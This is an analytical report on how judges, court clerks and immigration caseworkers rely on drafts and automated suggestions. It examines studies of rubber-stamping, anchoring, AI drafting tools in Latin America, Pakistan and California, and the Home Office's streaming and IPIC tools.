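| Draft with an outcome | "Judgment for the claimant for $2,200" | Sign it or write something else | Makes one result quicker than the others |
| Neutral form | "The last payment was on ___. The claim is / is not in time." | Find the date and choose | Draws attention to some questions and away from others |
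| Case summary | "Unpaid card balance of $2,200; defendant served; no answer" | Decide, then write or choose an order | May leave out a decisive fact, such as the age of the debt |

Filling out the neutral form takes longer than signing a finished draft, but it makes the judge look for the date. Its usefulness depends on which questions it includes. A form with a question about the date but none about identity theft would help only some defendants.

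### When lawyers write the draft

Judges worked from other people's drafts long before software produced any. American judges often ask lawyers to propose findings of fact and conclusions of law, the parts of a ruling that set out what happened and how the law applies. Steiker, Marcus and Posel's *The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* examines how judges in Harris County, Texas, used such proposals when death row prisoners challenged their convictions or sentences.

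Prosecutors in these 191 cases proposed 21,275 separate findings and conclusions. Judges adopted 20,261 of them (95%) word for word, according to the study's figures as quoted in Techdirt's *In Harris County, Texas, The Death Penalty Is Applied With A Judicial Rubber Stamp* (2018). Judges adopted the entire set in 183 cases, and in 167 they signed the prosecutors' document without changing the heading. The two sides disagreed about the facts in every case, the Death Penalty Information Center notes.

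It follows that the 1,014 proposals the judges did not adopt word for word all came from eight cases. That is an average of 127 per case, more than the 111 proposals in the average case. Judges therefore nearly always signed the whole draft unchanged, and in the few remaining cases they rewrote or rejected much of it. They seldom corrected only a few points.

The prosecutors may often have been right, so a high adoption rate does not prove the findings wrong. But Steiker and colleagues found other signs that judges had barely read the drafts. Some judges signed the drafts soon after prosecutors filed them, and many left drafting and proofreading errors uncorrected. Sticky notes in the files suggested that prosecutors and judges had discussed the drafts without the other side.

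Convenience cannot fully explain the pattern, because Texas law requires both sides to file proposed findings, and the prisoner's draft would have been just as easy to sign. Steiker and colleagues point to other causes, including scarce resources, the way Texas selects its judges, review by the same court that imposed the conviction, and the lack of consequences for judges who rubber-stamp. A draft seems to have the most influence when it both saves work and supports the result the judge already expects.

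Draft findings are also hard to overturn once a judge signs them. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, which has the final say in these cases, usually defers to the trial judge's findings, and so do federal courts. A prisoner who says nobody weighed the evidence therefore has to overcome findings that the higher courts treat as the judge's own.

The leading case on findings drafted by the winning side's lawyer is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). A woman claimed that a city had refused her a job because of her sex. The trial judge ruled for her in a short memorandum and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt the winner's findings word for word, and warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But it held that even findings adopted this way are the court's own, and that an appeals court may reverse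 them only if they are clearly wrong. The Court was reassured that the judge in this case had set out the main findings first, let the city respond at length, and issued a final version that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft.

In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a death penalty case from Georgia, none of those safeguards was present. The prisoner alleged that the judge had asked the state's lawyers for a draft without telling the defence, then adopted it even though it described evidence from a witness who did not exist. The Supreme Court sent the case back for closer review of whether the state court's findings deserved deference. A similar problem would arise today if a judge signed an AI draft that contained an invented source.

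LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of cases and research on judges copying the parties' text, lists as one safeguard that the judge should filter out the parties' bias and advocacy. Unlike a prosecutor, software has no client to favour, which is an advantage. But bias in a court's own template is harder to spot than bias in a lawyer's draft, because readers know which side the lawyer's draft is likely to favour and can allow for it. The same template may also be used in thousands of cases.

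### Experiments on anchoring

A draft may also influence judges who have plenty of time, because people's judgments tend to move towards the first number or conclusion they see, an effect called anchoring. In *Sentencing Under Uncertainty* (2001), Englich and Mussweiler gave 19 German trial judges the same rape case with different sentencing demands from the prosecutor. Judges who saw a demand for 34 months imposed about 29 months on average, and those who saw a demand for 2 months imposed about 19.

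Even an irrelevant number can affect how much a judge awards. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked American federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. Some first had to rule on a plainly hopeless motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who never saw the motion awarded $1,249,000.

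These experiments are most relevant to drafts that propose an amount, such as a lawyer's fee, a monthly instalment or a sentence. They provide less evidence about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a debt is too old to sue over. The judges were also deciding short written scenarios with no opposing lawyer to challenge the number, although default cases have no opposing lawyer either.

### Prometea, Radar and Elis

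Three Latin American systems connect sorting directly to drafting. The public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires introduced Prometea in 2017, and its developers later adapted it into PretorIA for Colombia's Constitutional Court. Prometea drafts legal opinions that the office sends to the city's highest court. It does not write judgments, although press reports often suggest that it does. After a staff member enters a case number, the software reads the lower courts' rulings, compares them with past cases and proposes one of the office's standard opinions. Staff then answer a few questions to complete the draft.

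Prometea's developers said that it could find the right solution in about 20 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 opinions would take less than six hours. But the office reported that 1,000 opinions in housing cases took 45 working days with Prometea, down from 174 without it. Although the office worked almost four times as fast, people were evidently still doing most of the work.

Bloomberg reported in 2018 that judges had approved Prometea's suggested solution in all 33 cases decided by then. That record is consistent with a true rejection rate of up to about 9%, because there were so few cases. The office had also chosen these routine cases because they were alike. To tell whether the drafts influenced the judges, one would need to know how often the same court agreed with opinions the office's lawyers had written unaided.

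In November 2018, a civil chamber of the state court of Minas Gerais, Brazil, used the court's Radar system to decide 280 cases in less than a second. That figure covers only the last step. Radar had already searched for cases that made the same request, and judges had written a standard ruling based on precedents from higher courts. The chamber then approved the ruling once, and Radar entered it in every case in the group.

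The main risk is grouping cases wrongly, as it is when VICTOR matches appeals to themes. If 2% of the 280 cases did not belong in the group, five or six parties would have received a ruling on someone else's dispute.

Elis sorts tax collection cases in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco. It checks whether the debt details are consistent, whether the case is in the right court and whether the time limit has passed, then prepares the matching order for a judge. Brazil's National Council of Justice reported in 2019 that staff needed about eighteen months to sort 70,000 cases by hand, whereas Elis could process just over 80,000 in 15 days. In a test on 5,247 cases, it classed 4,447 as ready to proceed, 640 as past the time limit and 160 as having errors in their details.

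The 640 cases show that automated drafting can help people who never respond, because Elis checks the dates every time and can attach a draft that ends the case. But if the software gets a date wrong, the draft favours the wrong side, and the Council's speed figures do not measure how often that happens.

The best-known figures for all three systems date from their first years, so they do not show how the systems perform in 2026 or whether staff still use them the same way.

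### Summaries and highlighting

A court worried that drafts might steer its judges could give them help with reading instead. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of AI reading help on 206 law students, who had to find particular passages in legal complaints and judge the quality of the complaints. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting in the complaint, some saw both and some saw neither.

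Highlighting cut the students' time by 30% without reducing quality on any of the study's measures. The summary made no difference to speed or quality. Students who had both were faster than those with no help but slower than those who had only the highlighting, possibly because highlighting takes readers straight to the relevant passage of the complaint, while a summary adds more text to read and check against the original.

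An earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe found that checking time also depends on which words are highlighted. Two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Their average time per complaint fell from 148 seconds to 83 when the highlighting marked the words that had most influenced the AI model. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary did not save time.

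With highlighting, the judge still sees the whole text and can notice a passage the software missed. But a busy judge may read only the highlighted parts. If the software highlights the sum owed but not the date of the last payment, the result may then be the same as with a poor summary. The students in the experiment did not have to decide who should win, so it cannot show whether either tool would change a ruling. The summaries were also only one sentence long, while current tools can produce several pages with references to the file.

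### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest trial of AI with working judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built a chatbot, JudgeGPT (also the title of the paper by Ferrari and colleagues), and studied 1,559 judges in 118 trial courts. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and could search about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. Judges received a draft only if they asked for one.

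The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. The first, with 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it and check its answers. The second, with 180, received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 took the general course but had no access to JudgeGPT. Training judges to use the tool greatly increased its use. Judges in the first group sent an average of about 212 prompts, compared with about 25 in the second.

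In nearly 60% of the prompts, judges asked for general information about the law. In about a fifth, they had already made the decision and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they handed over substantive work, such as choosing the result or writing the reasons. One judge, for example, described a smuggling case and asked whether the accused was entitled to bail. Such a request creates the same risk as a ready-made draft, although here the judge chose to take that risk.

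Districts with a larger share of trained judges resolved more cases. When 20% of a district's judges had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course (the median level), the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. The researchers had case numbers only for whole districts, so they compared changes between districts with more and fewer trained judges.

The size of that gain is hard to believe. An average district has about 20 judges, so four of them would have produced the 1,848 extra cases, or roughly 450 each. That is about two extra cases for every prompt they sent. The number of cases resolved nationally also rose by 50% in 2024, the year of the comparison, and the method removes this increase only if it affected all districts alike. The paper's summary statistics also give a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, which cannot exceed 1, possibly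 because of a labelling error. An alternative calculation based on the number of trained judges also showed an increase, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

Mehmood and colleagues did not report which side won the cases in their trial. They looked for bias by having a language model score the wording of the judges' opinions for hostility to women and favouritism towards Islam, and found no significant change. But judges can write neutral opinions and still rule for landlords more often than before. Comparing the share of claimants, tenants or defendants who won before each group of judges would have tested for this directly.

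The main evidence on the quality of decisions is the appeal rate, which fell by less than 1%. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and it was not statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. Even a firm result would be weak evidence about quality, because only about 19 in every 1,000 resolved cases led to an appeal. If the tool caused the wrong side to win in 10 of every 1,000 cases, and the losers appealed at the usual rate, appeals would rise by only about 0.2 per 1,000 cases, which is close to the size of the fall measured in the trial.

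Even when a ruling is wrong, the losing party will appeal only if they know about it, can afford an appeal and believe it is worth the trouble. The people most exposed to a bad draft often meet none of these conditions. The appeal rate also falls if a tool helps judges close cases that the parties have settled or abandoned, even if no ruling gets better. The trial's records end in December 2024, too early to include every appeal from that year's cases. Reversals would be better evidence, but they may take several years to appear.

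The quality of the opinions does not seem to have declined. A language model compared opinions that each judge wrote before and after the training, and rated the later one better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, against 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers compared a sample of the same pairs, and their choices matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's. But the judges submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course, so they may have chosen their better ones. The difference was also statistically uncertain.

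### AI drafts in American courts

American judges already use AI fairly widely. For a survey published in 2026, researchers at Northwestern University contacted a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 replied. About 62% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most commonly for legal research, and 22% used one every week or every day. Since most of the judges did not reply, the share of the full sample who had used AI could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the others had, to 91%, if all of them had.

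A draft can also become an order before the judge has checked it properly. In 2025, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, such as invented quotations. Each told the Senate that a staff member had used AI to help write the draft, and that the draft went onto the docket before the usual review.

California's courts are testing a more formal arrangement. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot of Learned Hand, an "AI clerk" that combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that it can condense hundreds of pages of filings. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that six civil judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summaries of motions and help with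 tentative rulings. The Los Angeles contract is worth about $314,000. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement that gives seven civil and probate attorneys access, mainly to draft research memos. Its court says it does not use the tool for tentative rulings.

A tentative ruling is a draft that a California judge releases before the hearing. In many courtrooms it becomes the final order unless a party gives notice, usually by the afternoon before the hearing, that it wants to argue. Both sides can read the draft and object, whereas a defendant in a default case seldom does. But the party who would lose has to act quickly, and may argue differently if it learns that software wrote the first version.

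Parties may never learn that AI helped draft a ruling in their case. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether the people whose cases are used in the tests know about them. Their policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge who rewrites one paragraph of a draft need not disclose that AI wrote the rest. The Los Angeles court says it tests the tool on motions judges have already decided, but the contract also allows tests on live cases.

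The contract also covers some criminal matters, permitting use on motions to exclude evidence from criminal trials and on requests from people challenging their convictions. At a lunch for judges in March, two senior judges said the tool could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One judge who attended understood that it might write tentative decisions on whether a petition should go forward, and feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court has since said it has no plans for such use, although the contract allows it. Learned Hand's founder says the company would first have to test the tool for bias and develop it jointly with the court.

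Testing on old motions is a sensible way to check whether the drafts are accurate without putting anyone's case at risk. It cannot show whether the drafts influence judges, because the judges ruled before the software wrote anything. To measure that, the court could give judges the same set of closed files, with the original rulings removed and a draft attached to a random half. If the judges granted more motions when a draft recommended granting them than when they had no draft, the difference would show how much the drafts had swayed them.

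## How far clerks and judges follow automated suggestions

Most courts that sort cases with software still have staff check at least some of its suggestions. These checks help only if staff reject the wrong suggestions without also rejecting the right ones.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. A person makes a commission error by adopting a wrong suggestion without examining it, and an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake by overriding a correct suggestion.

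All three could happen in the $2,200 debt claim. The clerk makes a commission error if the software marks the claim as filed on time and the clerk enters judgment even though the dates in the file show it was late. The clerk makes an omission error if the software checks only signatures and service and the clerk therefore never looks at the dates. A clerk who has seen many false alarms may also ignore the software's correct warning that the debt is too old.

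### What a human check adds

Suppose software sorts 10,000 filings and gets 95% of them right. Staff check every suggestion and catch half of the 500 errors, which leaves 250. They also wrongly override 1% of the 9,500 correct suggestions, which adds 95 new errors. The final error rate is 3.45%, down from 5%.

| Software is right | Staff catch | Staff wrongly override | Errors left | Errors added | Final error rate |
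|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Half the errors | 1% of correct suggestions | 250 | 95 | 3.45% |
| 95% | None | None | 500 | 0 | 5% |
| 95% | Half the errors | 5% of correct suggestions | 250 | 475 | 7.25% |
| 99% | Half the errors | 1% of correct suggestions | 50 | 99 | 1.49% |

In the last row, staff are as careful as those in the first row, but they make the results worse. The software alone would have been wrong only 1% of the time, so staff have few errors to catch and many correct answers they could change by mistake. They would probably override the software less often once they learned it was reliable, but they might then catch fewer of its errors too.

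If software is right 95% of the time, having staff check its suggestions reduces errors only if they catch mistakes at more than 19 times the rate at which they override correct suggestions. At 99% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 99. A clerk who accepts every suggestion without reading it is as accurate as the software and works much faster than one who checks, so a supervisor who looks only at speed and overall accuracy may think that clerk is doing the job well.

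### Checking default judgments in California

Courts made many mistakes of this kind before they had any software to follow. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted default judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts (*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*). They used a checklist of the legal requirements, developed with court staff. In 37 cases, the court should have required the claimant to amend its papers first. In four, it should have reduced the sum. Four others had major defects, such as missing evidence or a debt that was too old, that should have prevented a default judgment.

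Four in 100 is a small count, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Even so, Worledge and colleagues estimate that this court alone may enter many hundreds of wrong judgments a year in debt cases. The 37 cases are harder to interpret, because many of those claimants could presumably have corrected their papers and won anyway.

The researchers found major defects in six of a second sample of 100 requests for default judgment. The court had rejected none of the 100 on the grounds the researchers checked. Its attorneys may have as little as four minutes per case, and an average file has 55 pages. The law students who checked the files for the audit took 14 minutes on average, and three of them reviewed each case. Even so, pairs of students gave the same answer only 85% of the time on whether the claimant had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time.

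The researchers then built an AI "Default Assistant" and tested it in the law-student simulation mentioned earlier. For each of seven requirements, the assistant finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations, confirms that they appear in the file, and recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with an explanation. Users can click a quotation to see the original page. The study randomly assigned 66 students to work with or without these recommendations, after 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. The students had up to ten minutes per case.

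The assistant raised average accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%, or 12.6 seconds. Checking all seven requirements would therefore take a little over four minutes with the assistant and nearly six without it. The gains varied considerably by requirement. The defect counts in the table are calculated from the study's reported rates and the 217 reviews in each group.

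| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Defects caught without AI | Defects caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 91% | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 87% | 92% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
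| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 90% | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 99% | No defects | No defects |

Recall fell for the debtor's address and the written-off balance, by two cases and one case respectively, which chance could easily explain. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. On the time limit, students with the assistant made about 22 fewer errors, and about 20 of the errors they avoided were rejections of valid claims.

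Students caught 87 of 105 defects with the assistant and 81 without it. All of the improvement came from comparing the request with the complaint. On the other six requirements combined, they caught 69 defects with the assistant and 70 without it. This matters because the court, unlike the students, hardly ever rejected a claim, so a tool that mainly prevented false alarms would do little for its defendants. The results were more encouraging for the most serious defects, where the share that students rejected rose from 79% to 86% with the assistant.

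The scoring makes the comparison harder to interpret. If a student ran out of time, the website recorded the unfinished requirements as satisfied. Students without the assistant worked more slowly, so they may never have reached some of the defects they missed. But the rule also credited them with a correct answer whenever an unfinished requirement was in fact satisfied, as most were. It is therefore unclear which group the rule favoured overall, or how much of the assistant's benefit came from speed rather than better judgement.

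The students sometimes departed from the assistant's suggestions. On the time limit, the assistant alone was right 86% of the time and students using it were right 88% of the time, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. On comparing the request with the complaint, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time but students using it were right only 90% of the time, so they overrode a correct suggestion in at least 3% of those reviews. The study does not report how often students accepted a wrong suggestion, which would be the most direct measure of automation bias.

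This is good evidence that the assistant can help novices who have a checklist and ten minutes per case. It is weaker evidence about experienced attorneys who have four minutes. They might benefit more because they have less time to search, or they might check the quotations less carefully. The experiment also lasted only four hours, too short for users to grow complacent. Worledge and colleagues, who built the tool they tested, raise this concern and plan a year-long study at the court before any permanent use.

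### Judges and risk scores

Studies suggest that judges often disregard software. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores, which estimate how likely someone is to miss a court date or commit another offence. Courts, mostly in the United States, use the scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score based on nine factors. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. Yet their rates of wrongly expecting a new offence and of failing to anticipate one did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

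The rate at which judges agree with a score can overstate its influence, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it. If they agree 70% of the time but would have made the recommended decision 65% of the time anyway, the score shifted only about one decision in 20. The trial's 1,891 cases were enough to detect a large effect. But if the researchers divided the cases evenly, the trial could easily have missed a change of three percentage points in an outcome that occurs about 30% of the time.

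Other studies in the review also find modest effects. In one experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, participants who received advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so they must have rejected some good advice. Judges in Virginia also often overrode recommendations based on a score that identified people who could safely avoid prison. The score's influence declined over time, whereas growing complacency would have increased it.

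Some of these overrides were sensible. In a study of 62 judges, a minority made better decisions than the algorithm would have. These judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

Overrides can also introduce bias, which limits what a test of the software alone can establish. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommendation tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Worledge and colleagues changed defendants' names in case files to suggest different races and genders, and found almost no difference in the Default Assistant's accuracy. That is reassuring about the assistant, but a reviewer could still follow its warnings more readily for some defendants than for others.

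Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias. Their conclusion seems reasonable for judges who use risk scores, although the good studies cover only a few tools. It is much less certain for clerks who sort filings, because the review excludes research on case classification and the two jobs differ in ways that could affect how often people override the software.

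One difference between clerks and judges is how far they can trust their software. A common measure of pretrial risk scores is how well they separate people who go on to miss court or reoffend from those who do not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A survey of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so judges have good reason to doubt such scores. A clerk whose software is right 19 times out of 20 has much less reason to doubt any particular suggestion.

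Judges also know things that the score leaves out, because they hear from the lawyers and see the defendant. A clerk usually has only the PDF that the software processed. To disagree with the software, the clerk has to find and reread the relevant line, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

Bail decisions are also far more visible than a clerk's decision to accept a label, because the judge's name is on the order and both sides may object in the courtroom. Nobody is present to object when a clerk accepts the wrong label for a cardholder's answer.

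Judges seem to take more shortcuts in some settings. The review describes a 1975 study of bail hearings in which judges said they weighed many factors, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. The Harris County judges who signed prosecutors' findings word for word behaved similarly. So the frequent overrides of risk scores may reflect distrust of a particular kind of software more than a general habit of checking independently.

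### What time pressure does

A clerk's work may be more like reading medical images than setting bail, since clerks and image readers both judge one item after another from what is on the screen. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate in view. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

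In a medical study by Rosbach and colleagues, AI improved the experts' performance overall but also introduced an automation bias rate of about 7%. The researchers counted cases in which an expert had been right alone and then changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. They cite earlier studies in other medical fields that found rates of 6% to 11%.

Time pressure made these reversals more serious, because the experts moved closer to the AI's number and ended up further from the truth. It did not make the reversals more frequent. The shift toward the AI's number is related to the anchoring seen when judges receive a draft. With a time limit, the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight in their final answers, but still slightly less than they gave their own first estimate.

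The finding about frequency is more relevant to a clerk who chooses between categories, because a filing is either docketed as an answer or not, while a percentage can be only slightly wrong. The result is mildly reassuring, although it comes from a small group of specialists. Earlier experiments on time pressure had mixed results. In some, people relied more on automation, and in others they relied on it less.

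In the same study, experts with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided answers, depended less on the AI. Courts that give high-volume review to new or temporary staff are therefore likely to see more reliance than these experts showed. The law students in the California experiment were also new to debt cases, yet they corrected some of the software's mistakes. They had a detailed checklist and more time than the court's attorneys, which may have helped.

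### How a workload label becomes evidence

The best-documented example of staff working with automated labels on a large scale comes from the United Kingdom's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration. From 2015, its staff used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk, so that managers could divide up the work. The tool resembled court triage, although Home Office staff are not court clerks and they decide applications as well as sort them.

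David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined the tool twice. In *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, Bolt (2017) warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". The Home Office strongly rejected the criticism. It later stressed that the ratings were only indicative and that staff did not approve every green application or refuse every red one.

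The figures support the Home Office on the red applications. These are the results for visitor visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017, with the number of decisions that officers there were expected to make in a day:

| Rating | Applications | Approved | Refused | Daily target per officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 35 |
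| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 25 |

If green counts as advice to approve and red as advice to refuse, officers followed the advice in 82% of green and red cases. They followed it 96% of the time when it was green but only about half the time when it was red.

By 2019, officers were approving 99.5% of applications rated green and 55% of those rated red from visitors from Africa, according to Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*. The inspector watched an officer approve two linked red applications after examining the evidence. Bolt was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, but less sure that they judged every green application on its merits.

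High approval rates for green applications could simply mean that the tool was good at identifying strong ones, so they do not prove that the label influenced officers. But the label also changed how much time officers had for each case. At the targets in the table, an officer had about six minutes for a green application and about 17 for a red one. An officer with less time is less likely to find a reason to refuse an application, so some of the agreement would have occurred even if the tool had assigned colours at random.

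The rating also affected who decided an application and whether a manager reviewed the decision. At Croydon, new officers began with green applications. In 2017, the office also trained some assistants to decide the lowest-risk applications, and they received less instruction on some parts of the work than full officers. Managers had to review decisions that went against the rating but did not routinely review those that agreed with it. Over the two months in the table, more than 3,600 visitor decisions went against the rating, which gave each of Croydon's five managers about 18 to review a day.

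By 2019, officers needed a manager's permission to approve a red application, or to refuse a green one when no adverse information had come in and nobody had carried out extra checks. The Home Office's review rules stated that green cases "should normally fall to be issued". Requiring a second opinion on unusual decisions is a sensible safeguard, but it made following a red or green rating easier than departing from it. It also did not catch omission errors in green applications, where an officer had accepted the low-risk label and missed a problem.

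Settlement applications, from people who wanted to live in the UK, offer a partial comparison. Officers had a single target of 12 a day for all colours. In the same two months, Croydon approved 72% of red settlement applications and 62.5% of amber ones, although red was meant to indicate higher risk. This fits the idea that a label has less influence when it does not determine how much time a case gets. But settlement applications also differed in other ways, and the tool may have predicted settlement decisions badly.

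Records from Croydon show staff using the label as a reason for their decisions. Of 40 approved visitor applications sampled, 13 had almost identical template notes that included "Streamed Green" and "Risk assessment – Low" but no facts about the applicant. According to Bolt, when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating as a defence. The same managers had told inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk.

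One approved applicant, rated amber, wanted to stay for three months with his wife, who had just over £400 in her account. The note recorded that staff had completed a second level of extra checks, but the Home Office later admitted that staff had done none of them. The template made an unsupported approval look carefully considered, and a template order could do the same in a court.

A small technical change could also alter how closely officers looked at a case. Croydon staff recalled that temporarily deleting one question from the tool had turned some green applications amber, which meant more checks, even though nothing about those applicants had changed. In interviews for the 2020 report, staff also worried about over-reliance on the tool and a loss of skill in assessing risk, made worse by high turnover.

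The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020, after legal action by the campaign groups JCWI and Foxglove, and introduced an "interim workflow routing solution", according to EIN, an immigration-law information service. ICIBI's later *An inspection of visit visa operations* found that the new system appeared to comply with equality law, but this finding does not show how far officers follow the system's routing.

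### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) illustrates how screen design can encourage staff to accept automated suggestions. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which case staff should act on next, and how. In evidence to the ICO, the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, the Home Office said that this saved staff from searching for "the next suitable action or record to consider".

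Much of the public information about IPIC comes from training manuals that the Home Office released after requests by campaigners. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint about the tool, describes the manuals. A caseworker can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, but must choose a reason from a menu to reject it. In cases being prepared for removal from the UK, the caseworker must also update other systems after a rejection, so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again.

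The time limits for reversing a choice are also unequal. In removal cases, a caseworker has five days to reverse an acceptance and 20 to reverse a rejection, so there is much less time to correct a hasty acceptance.

The Home Office says the reasons on the menu help it find faults in the rules and data, which is a reasonable explanation for having one. It also says that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. Accepting a recommendation takes work too, because staff still have to enter the action in the main case systems before anything happens. It is therefore hard to say which choice takes longer overall, but accepting is quicker at the moment of decision.

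An internal evaluation found that staff accepted more cases with IPIC than under the previous process. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but better recommendations could also explain the increase. To tell the two apart, the Home Office would need to know how many of the extra acceptances were correct. The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejection, so the menu of reasons may have added effort without providing much of the information meant to justify it.

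A form can also steer people by leaving out an option. Privacy International describes a related tool for reviewing whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The tool could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker, but not ending the tracking. The manual told staff to consider whether tracking was proportionate at all, but the review form had no standard text for ending it. In a court, a screen that offered a clerk only "fast track" and "standard track" would similarly discourage the clerk from sending a case straight to a judge.

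Privacy International argues that the Home Office's reviews of automated suggestions are too superficial to count as meaningful human involvement, which is partly a question of law. Nobody seems to have tested how these reviews affect staff decisions there. A court could run such a test fairly easily by requiring a reason only for rejections on half of its screens, and for both acceptances and rejections on the other half. If staff rejected more suggestions on the second set of screens, and a careful reading of the files showed that most of the additional rejections were right, then requiring reasons only for rejections had been discouraging justified overrides.

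Explanations can also help or hurt. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which people who saw the features that had influenced an AI's prediction became more likely to accept its mistakes. Their Default Assistant shows quotations instead, because users can check them against the source. It generally saved students the most time when they would otherwise have had to search several pages for a particular fact.

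Quotations help reviewers catch commission errors more than omission errors. If the assistant quotes a payment date from the wrong account, a reviewer who opens the page can see the mistake. If it misses a page that shows an earlier payment date, the quotation will be genuine but the recommendation may still be wrong. To find the missing page, the reviewer would have to search the rest of the file, which takes the time the assistant was meant to save.

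## Why errors in routine routing go unnoticed

If software misroutes a filing and the clerk accepts the result, someone may still discover the error. The losing party may appeal or complain, an auditor may find the mistake in the court's records, or a judge may notice that the file is incomplete. In high-volume work, all of these checks are weak, mostly for reasons that have little to do with software.

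### Appeals and complaints

A court usually assigns a label, a queue or a template without making a ruling, so there is nothing to appeal yet. The party has to wait for a judgment and then show that the routing affected the outcome. Many cases never reach judgment because the parties settle or one gives up.

An appeal court normally works from the lower court's record. Suppose again that software dockets the cardholder's answer in someone else's case. The record of the $2,200 claim then shows proof of service but no answer, and the default judgment follows correctly from that record. To show the mistake, the cardholder has to produce a copy of the answer and persuade the trial court to reopen the case.

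The cardholder also has to know there is something to object to, and scheduling orders like Hillsborough County's do not show this. A lawyer who handles such cases every week might spot an odd deadline or a missing hearing, but self-represented litigants usually have no other cases to compare theirs with.

The opposing side may notice the error but has little reason to report it. In a debt case, the plaintiff company's lawyers are best placed to see that the court has lost the defendant's answer, and their client benefits if nobody notices. Lawyers owe courts a duty of candour, but this helps only if someone at the firm checks the post it has received against the docket.

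A complaint rate depends on both how often the court makes mistakes and how often a mistake leads to a complaint. In this invented example, parties with lawyers complain about half of the errors that affect them, while parties without lawyers complain about one in 20.

| | Cases | Errors | Complaints | Error rate | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties with lawyers | 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 2% | 1% |
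| Parties without lawyers | 5,000 | 200 | 10 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 60 | 3% | 0.6% |

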